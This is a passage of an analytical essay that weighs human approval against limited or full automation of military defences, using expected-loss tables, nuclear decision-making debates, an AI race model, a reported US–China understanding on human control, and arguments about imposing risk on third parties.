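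Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 a year. Using it fully for one year has an expected loss of 0.2, but people learn whether it is harmful. If they can then withdraw it, they have a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second year, so the trial is worth 0.4 overall. If they can't withdraw it, the expected loss over the two years is 0.4. Gans shows that even when adoption is permanent, starting on a small scale can be worthwhile if people are not too pessimistic.

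Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people would notice fairly soon. But a defender learns almost nothing about a rare malfunction from years without one. After ten such years, the chance that the true probability is the higher of the two possible values falls only from 50% to 49.5%. That strengthens the case for tests in which engineers create the faults themselves.

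### Handing over control in stages

So far the defender has had to choose between waiting and automating. A defender can often do better by changing the options.

One option is to hand over control in stages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that a regulator first decide whether to release a system or test it in a restricted setting, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the loss table, the defender could use limited automation during the year of tests, then move to full automation if the tests go well or keep limited automation if they go badly. The expected loss over ten years is about 70 units, compared with 81 if the defender relies on human approval during the test year and 89 if it uses limited automation for all ten years.

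A trial is useful only if it can't itself cause the disaster. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, similarly argues that a pilot lets a firm learn without commitment only if the possible loss is bounded and a real decision remains afterwards. A navy that gave one ship an unlimited automatic system would meet neither condition if that ship could start a war. It would be safer to give many ships a narrow set of automatic measures and then widen the set.

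The people who run the trial may want to go faster than they should. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator overseeing a firm that cares too little about harm or too much about success, and that may know more than the regulator does. The best policy in their model is a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator tightens or loosens as evidence comes in. A firm that goes slower than the cap is probably keeping its options open in case of bad news, which suits the regulator as well.

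Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst combination of motives and hidden knowledge the firm might have. The regulator is pessimistic about the firm but uses ordinary probabilities for the technology. For a defender, the cap might limit how many bases may automate each year, or how much damage an automatic measure may do. The model doesn't include a rival country, though, so it can't show how much speed a defender should give up when an enemy is also automating.

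Another change is to let the machine take only reversible actions by itself, such as isolating a computer, blocking some traffic or sending a radio warning, while a person approves anything permanent. This is one way to decide what the machine may do alone under limited automation. But an action that is easy to reverse can still have permanent effects. An engineer can reconnect a hospital's network in seconds, but a patient may have died while it was off.

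The defender can also make a missed attack less damaging, for example with spare equipment or copies of data that an attacker can't reach. Suppose these measures cut every loss from a fast attack by 60%. At the baseline probabilities, the expected yearly loss falls to 8 units under human approval, 4.1 under limited automation and 12.4 under full automation. Limited automation still ranks first, but human approval now beats full automation because these measures remove much of the benefit of responding quickly. They may also help the defender recover from a malfunction, which a faster response would not.

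### Deciding under attack

Nuclear planners have long argued about how to avoid making an irreversible decision too early. According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023), the United States adopted a policy in 1979 that lets the president launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. The warheads would arrive in about 30 minutes and launching takes at least five, so the warning crews, the advisers and the president have at most about 25 minutes between them. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

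Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposes another choice, called "decide under attack". Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded North America's air defences. The president could order submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles to respond a few hours later. If no warheads arrived, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry it out.

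| | Launch at once | Do nothing | Order a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | Retaliation | Possibly no retaliation | Retaliation hours later, even if the president is dead |
| **False alarm** | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

The proposal applies the logic of option value. By waiting until the warheads land or fail to land, the president gets far better evidence than any sensor could give and can still decide whether to retaliate. The delay does little harm because submarines at sea would survive the attack.

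Winnefeld admits that a false alarm could still lead to an order, and that the president could then die or lose contact with the forces before cancelling it. Winnefeld calls this combination extremely unlikely, which is fair if the events are independent. But Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy could make several warning systems report a false attack at once and then disrupt communications. They answer that commanders would have hours to find another way to reach the forces, since no bombs would have fallen. That is probably right, but the plan's safety then depends on communications that an enemy has strong reason to attack.

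The original argument for the proposal is based on changes in technology. Computers increasingly interpret the warning data, and operators may no longer see the raw signals. Engineers have few real missile launches to train such systems on. Because the correct answer is nearly always "no attack", the operators may also come to trust the system more than they should.

Opponents mostly worry about deterrence. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly, arguing that it complicates an enemy's plans and so makes an attack less likely. If the United States took its missiles off alert, it would want to put them back on alert in a crisis, and Russia might strike before the United States had finished. Crews who no longer trained for a daily mission might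 also make more mistakes.

Hustus (2015) argues in *Keeping ICBMs "On Alert" Enhances Presidential Decision-Making* that taking missiles off alert gives the president no more time to think and only delays the launch once the president has decided. With the missiles on alert, an attacker would have to use at least 500 weapons and still could not be sure of destroying them before they were launched.

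These are good objections to removing the option of a prompt launch, but Winnefeld would keep that option for cases in which the president is certain. A delayed order also does what Hustus thinks taking missiles off alert can't do, because the president can change the decision after seeing whether the attack was real. The objections apply more directly to Falcone and colleagues, who want the new policy to replace the old one. They argue that having the option of a prompt launch will push a president towards haste. Keeping it therefore preserves some deterrence, but also some of the pressure the proposal was meant to remove.

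Both sides see value in forces that can survive a first strike. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, looks for ways to make an accident less likely without making a deliberate attack more likely. Ford suggests missile defences and especially command links that would survive an attack, so that a president would not have to respond immediately. Chambers and colleagues also recommend stronger command links and more survivable forces. They expect much less from better missile warning, which would add only seconds or minutes in a large attack.

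A defender can't apply the proposal to every kind of response, because interception, unlike retaliation, can't wait until after the blow. The captain of the Stark could not have let the Exocets hit the ship before deciding whether to shoot them down. But a defender could have a machine stop missiles or block network traffic immediately, and leave any counter-attack to people who can wait for proof.

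## Risks one creates: adversaries who react and third parties who are exposed

An enemy who knows that a machine will respond to an attack at once may decide not to attack, or may build a similar machine. The calculations so far leave out these reactions by giving a fast attack the same yearly probability, 0.2, under every option. A fixed probability may be roughly right for freak signals and faulty sensors, but an attacker can watch what the defender does and plan around it.

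### Deterrence and provocation

Supporters of automation hope it will deter attacks. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Horowitz imagined that the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 had weapons that would automatically fire at any Soviet ship breaking the blockade. If the Soviets had known this, the decision to start a war would have been theirs, and they might have been more likely to turn back. But the Americans would have had to convince them that the weapons were real, and the weapons might have fired by accident.

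An automated defence deters only enemies who believe it is real, but it can malfunction whatever they believe. If the enemy thinks the system is a bluff, the defender bears the whole risk of a malfunction and deters nobody. A defender does far better by keeping human approval and convincing the enemy that it has automated. If the enemy then attacked half as often, the defender's expected loss would fall from 20 to 10.

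Suppose the defender adopts full automation and this halves the chance of a fast attack to 0.1. The expected loss falls only from 13.6 to 12.8, because the system already limits the loss from each attack to 10 units, so deterring an attack prevents little further loss. Even if nobody attacked an automated defender, the expected loss would be about 12, still more than the 8.9 for limited automation. An 8% rise in the malfunction probability, from 0.001 to 0.00108, would cancel the benefit of halving the chance of attack.

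The argument for automation is much stronger if human approval invites attacks. Suppose the chance of an attack on an automated defender is 0.2, and enemies attack twice as often when they know that a person must approve every response. The expected loss under human approval is then 40, and automation's advantage is about 26 units. If 0.2 is instead the chance of an attack under human approval, and automation halves it, the advantage is about 7 units. Anyone who claims that automation deters attacks should therefore say which option the estimate of 0.2 describes.

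An adversary may also respond by automating. If one side's system then acts on a false alarm, the other side's system will detect a real attack and retaliate, which will seem to confirm the original alarm. Suppose each system has a 0.001 chance of malfunctioning in a year, and either malfunction would start an exchange in which the defender loses 10,000 units. The yearly probability of that loss is then about 0.002. With the chance of an attack still at 0.1, full automation has an expected loss of 22.8, compared with 20 for human approval.

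A defender that requires human approval before responding is less exposed to the rival's mistakes. If the rival's system malfunctions, the defender suffers one more fast attack, with a loss of 100. At a rate of 0.001 a year, such malfunctions add only 0.1 to the expected annual loss. This assumes that people on the defender's side do not retaliate in a way that sets off the rival's system again.

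### Why dominance arguments fail

A defender can normally discard a dominated option without estimating any probabilities, but this is unsafe when the choice affects which state occurs. Suppose a defender with human approval is considering visible patrols, which cost 5 units a year and do not reduce the damage if an attack comes.

| Option | No attack | Attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| No patrols | 0 | 100 |
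| Patrols | 5 | 105 |

Dominance is an unreliable guide when the choice of defence affects the chance of an attack. Suppose an attack causes a loss of 100 units, and patrols add 5 units of loss whether or not an attack occurs. Going without patrols is 5 units better in both cases, so it dominates. But if the patrols cut the chance of an attack from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected loss is 15 units with them and 20 without. Lackey's 1982 dominance argument for nuclear disarmament has the same weakness.

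The usual remedy is to describe the states so that the defender's choice cannot change them. Here the states would be kinds of enemy instead of attacks. A determined enemy attacks whatever the defender does, an opportunist attacks only if there are no patrols, and a peaceful one never attacks.

| Option | Determined enemy | Opportunist | Peaceful enemy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No patrols | 100 | 100 | 0 |
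| Patrols | 105 | 5 | 5 |
| **Probability** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.8** |

Neither option dominates now, and the expected losses are still 20 and 15. The change also reverses the choice under minimax regret. The rule selects going without patrols in the first table, where that option has no regret in either state, but it selects patrols in the second, where the largest regret is 5 with patrols and 95 without. Maximin selects the same option in both tables, because the worst losses are 100 and 105 however the defender describes the states.

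The new table is reliable only if it includes enemies who might attack only because the defender is automating, perhaps to strike before the system is ready. A defender who omits them is assuming that automation can deter attacks but never provoke them.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can get ahead of one another by taking risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman think the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

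1. There are n teams. Each has a level of capability, c, and every value from 0 to μ is equally likely. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
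5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

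s = μ / (en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weak teams take the most risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from taking more risk to overtake it.

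The next table uses their formulas to work out the chance of disaster in four cases.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know their place in it, because a team that may already be winning has less reason to gamble. Once two hostile teams know that they are nearly level, the leader has to abandon most of its precautions to stay ahead. But in the third row, where there is less enmity, it is safer for teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability.

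All the risk in the table comes from rivalry, since a single planner in charge of every team would choose complete safety. The later models of AI adoption by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans leave out rivalry because they are about how fast a single society should adopt a technology.

A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. In the model, if being careful improves a team's performance enough to make up for half the speed it loses, the race with μ = 1 becomes the same as the one with μ = 2. For two hostile teams that know only their own capability, the chance of disaster then halves from 67% to 33%. The objection is a good one for faults that appear in everyday use, such as an air-defence system repeatedly locking on to friendly aircraft, because nobody wants a system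 with such faults. It does not help with a malfunction that happens once in a thousand years, because a navy can ignore that danger for decades without its system performing any worse.

The model also fits automated defence imperfectly, because a race to build the first powerful AI ends when one team wins, whereas rival navies can keep automating for decades and both succeed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, such as giving teams vague information about one another or having the race play out over time.

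Their result about information concerns what teams learn about their rivals' capabilities, so it does not directly contradict a common argument for talks between the United States and China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that each side should see enough of what the other fears, and how it is managing the danger, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Thorbecke wants governments to learn about each other's precautions as well, which they need to do to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also favour building trust and making agreements, and they warn that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of both.

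### What a mutual limit could change

The loss table can produce a similar trap. Suppose two rivals each choose how to defend themselves. If only one fully automates its defence, attacks on it fall to 0.1 a year, while attacks on the other rise to 0.3 because the automated side has less to fear from retaliation. If both automate, attacks on each return to 0.2 a year, but the probability of a malfunction doubles to 0.002. The table gives the defender's expected loss.

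| Defender's choice | Rival keeps human approval | Rival adopts full automation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 20 | 30 |
| Limited automation | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Full automation | 12.8 | 23.6 |

If limited automation is unavailable, each side does better by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and lose 23.6 units a year, although they would have lost only 20 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's reasoning is another dominance argument, and it fails if one side's restraint makes the other's more likely, which is what an agreement is meant to achieve.

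A side that cheats on the agreement gains about 7.2 units for every year the other fails to notice. Once the other side finds out and automates too, the cheating side loses about 3.6 units a year compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating therefore leaves a side better off unless the breakdown that follows lasts more than twice as long as the deception. Quick detection is therefore essential, but it will be difficult because an operator can change a weapon from manual to automatic with a switch.

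The two governments have reported a step in this direction. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was describing the agreement in a CNBC interview, not quoting a written text. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

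The United States and China have put narrower commitments in writing before. In November 2024 the White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary included the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. A list of understandings from September 2026 includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). But the two countries have avoided wider commitments, and both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain (Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

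A written text would matter because Bessent's wording leaves the main terms open to interpretation. A government could call an operation minor, or say a person is involved even if that person approves whatever the machine recommends. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure real control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. If the person wrongly approved half of the false alarms, and the system could then take any action, the expected loss with human approval would be 25 units instead of 20. If the two governments understand the terms differently, each may think the other is cheating.

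Even a rule that both sides kept would not prevent every fast attack, since a person can order a missile strike that arrives within minutes. It would mainly prevent a machine from starting a war by itself, and so stop two automated systems from provoking each other. At the baseline malfunction probability, human approval would have a lower expected loss than full automation only if attacks fell by about a third, from 0.2 to 0.13 a year.

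The rule would probably allow limited automation, because shooting down a missile or blocking network traffic is not a major operation. In the table, limited automation beats full automation whatever the rival does, so a defender who can use it has a reason for restraint even without an agreement. A government whose system had malfunctioned could also use the incident channel to tell its rival that the attack was a mistake, but this would help only if people on the other side had time to listen before their own system responded.

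### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

So far, losses have counted the same whether the attacker or the defender caused them. Many people would reject this. The passengers on Flight 655 had not threatened anyone or agreed to bear any risk to protect American ships.

Lackey made this kind of objection to nuclear deterrence in 1985, having earlier argued mainly from the number of deaths. The five countries practising deterrence had about a third of the world's population, but a nuclear winter would also kill people in countries without nuclear weapons. Lackey drew on the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk on someone is fair only if that person can impose a similar risk in return. Drivers meet this condition because they endanger one another about equally, but countries without nuclear weapons can't impose a similar risk on the nuclear powers, which also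 work hard to keep them from acquiring such weapons.

Lackey doubted that even America's allies had accepted the risk. Britain and France had built nuclear forces of their own, and opposition to American-backed missiles was growing in Belgium and the Netherlands. He also argued that the United States could not claim to have repaid the world by never starting a preventive nuclear war, because such restraint deserves no more special credit than driving sober.

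Lackey compares the danger of nuclear deterrence with that of driving. If a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, the winter would cause as many deaths as 10,000 years of driving. Deterrence would therefore kill more people on average than driving if it failed more than once every 10,000 years, and Lackey thought nobody could honestly expect it to last that long.

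The objection is stronger for some of the people an automated defence might harm than for others. Two rivals with automated weapons impose similar risks on each other, so by Fletcher's standard neither treats the other unfairly. Passengers on a neutral airline impose no such risk, so the objection is strongest for them. Citizens of the defending country are in between, because they benefit from the protection and may have voted for the government that chose it, though few will have heard of the system.

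A government can reply that it has a special duty to protect its own people. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* lists two beliefs common among philosophers who think morality is about more than producing the best outcome: we have special duties to people close to us, and our duties not to harm others are more demanding than our duties to help. Applied to a government, these beliefs conflict less than they may appear to, because a special duty to help does not normally include permission to harm outsiders. For example, a parent may rescue their own child before a stranger's, but may not kill the stranger's child to do it.

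Risks are harder to judge than certain harms. A complete ban on imposing risks would rule out driving, and Lazar points out that people routinely endanger others on the road for trivial reasons. Lazar's example of firefighters who start controlled burns to prevent bushfires is closer to automated defence. Many of Australia's fiercest fires began as controlled burns that got out of control when the weather changed. It would be wrong to start a burn when a reliable forecast predicts a dangerous wind, but it may be permissible if the firefighters have no reason to expect one. By the same reasoning, whether a navy may automate depends on how likely a malfunction is and what the navy has done to find out, as well as on the passengers' lack of consent.

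Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes, would give no extra weight to harm caused by one's own defence. The families of the dead on the Stark and on Flight 655 suffered the same kind of loss, whoever fired the missiles. A government that accepts ten deaths from attacks to avoid causing one death itself may be putting its own conscience ahead of other people's lives. This objection is strong against a very large extra weight but less convincing against a modest one, because most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save them.

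A defender can include this judgement by multiplying the loss from a malfunction by a weight, m. The break-even failure probability for full automation compared with human approval then becomes 16.4 / (10,000m − 2). When m is 1, self-inflicted harm counts the same as harm from an enemy. A value below 1 might suit a government that cares less about foreigners than about its own citizens, if most victims would be foreign.

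| Weight on self-inflicted harm (m) | Break-even for full automation against human approval | Break-even for limited automation against human approval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.00016 | 0.019 |

At the baseline malfunction probability of 0.001, human approval becomes better than full automation once m is above about 1.64. People who disagree only slightly about the moral weight of self-inflicted harm could therefore choose differently, even if they agree on all the probabilities and losses. Human approval becomes better than limited automation only if m is above about 187, which hardly anyone would defend. A defender should also expect estimates of the malfunction probability to be off by a factor of two or more, so the choice would remain uncertain even if everyone agreed on m.

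The weight m should also apply to mistakes people make. The loss table leaves these out, so a high m makes human approval look better than it is.

If the extra weight applies only to outsiders who have not agreed to the risk, the defender can reduce the overall weight by keeping them out of danger. Suppose harm to outsiders counts three times as much as other harm, and they would suffer half of the loss from a malfunction. The overall weight is then 2, and human approval is better than full automation at the baseline. If the navy moves the system away from airliners and merchant shipping, so that outsiders would suffer only a tenth of the same total loss, the weight falls to 1.2 and full automation is again the better choice.
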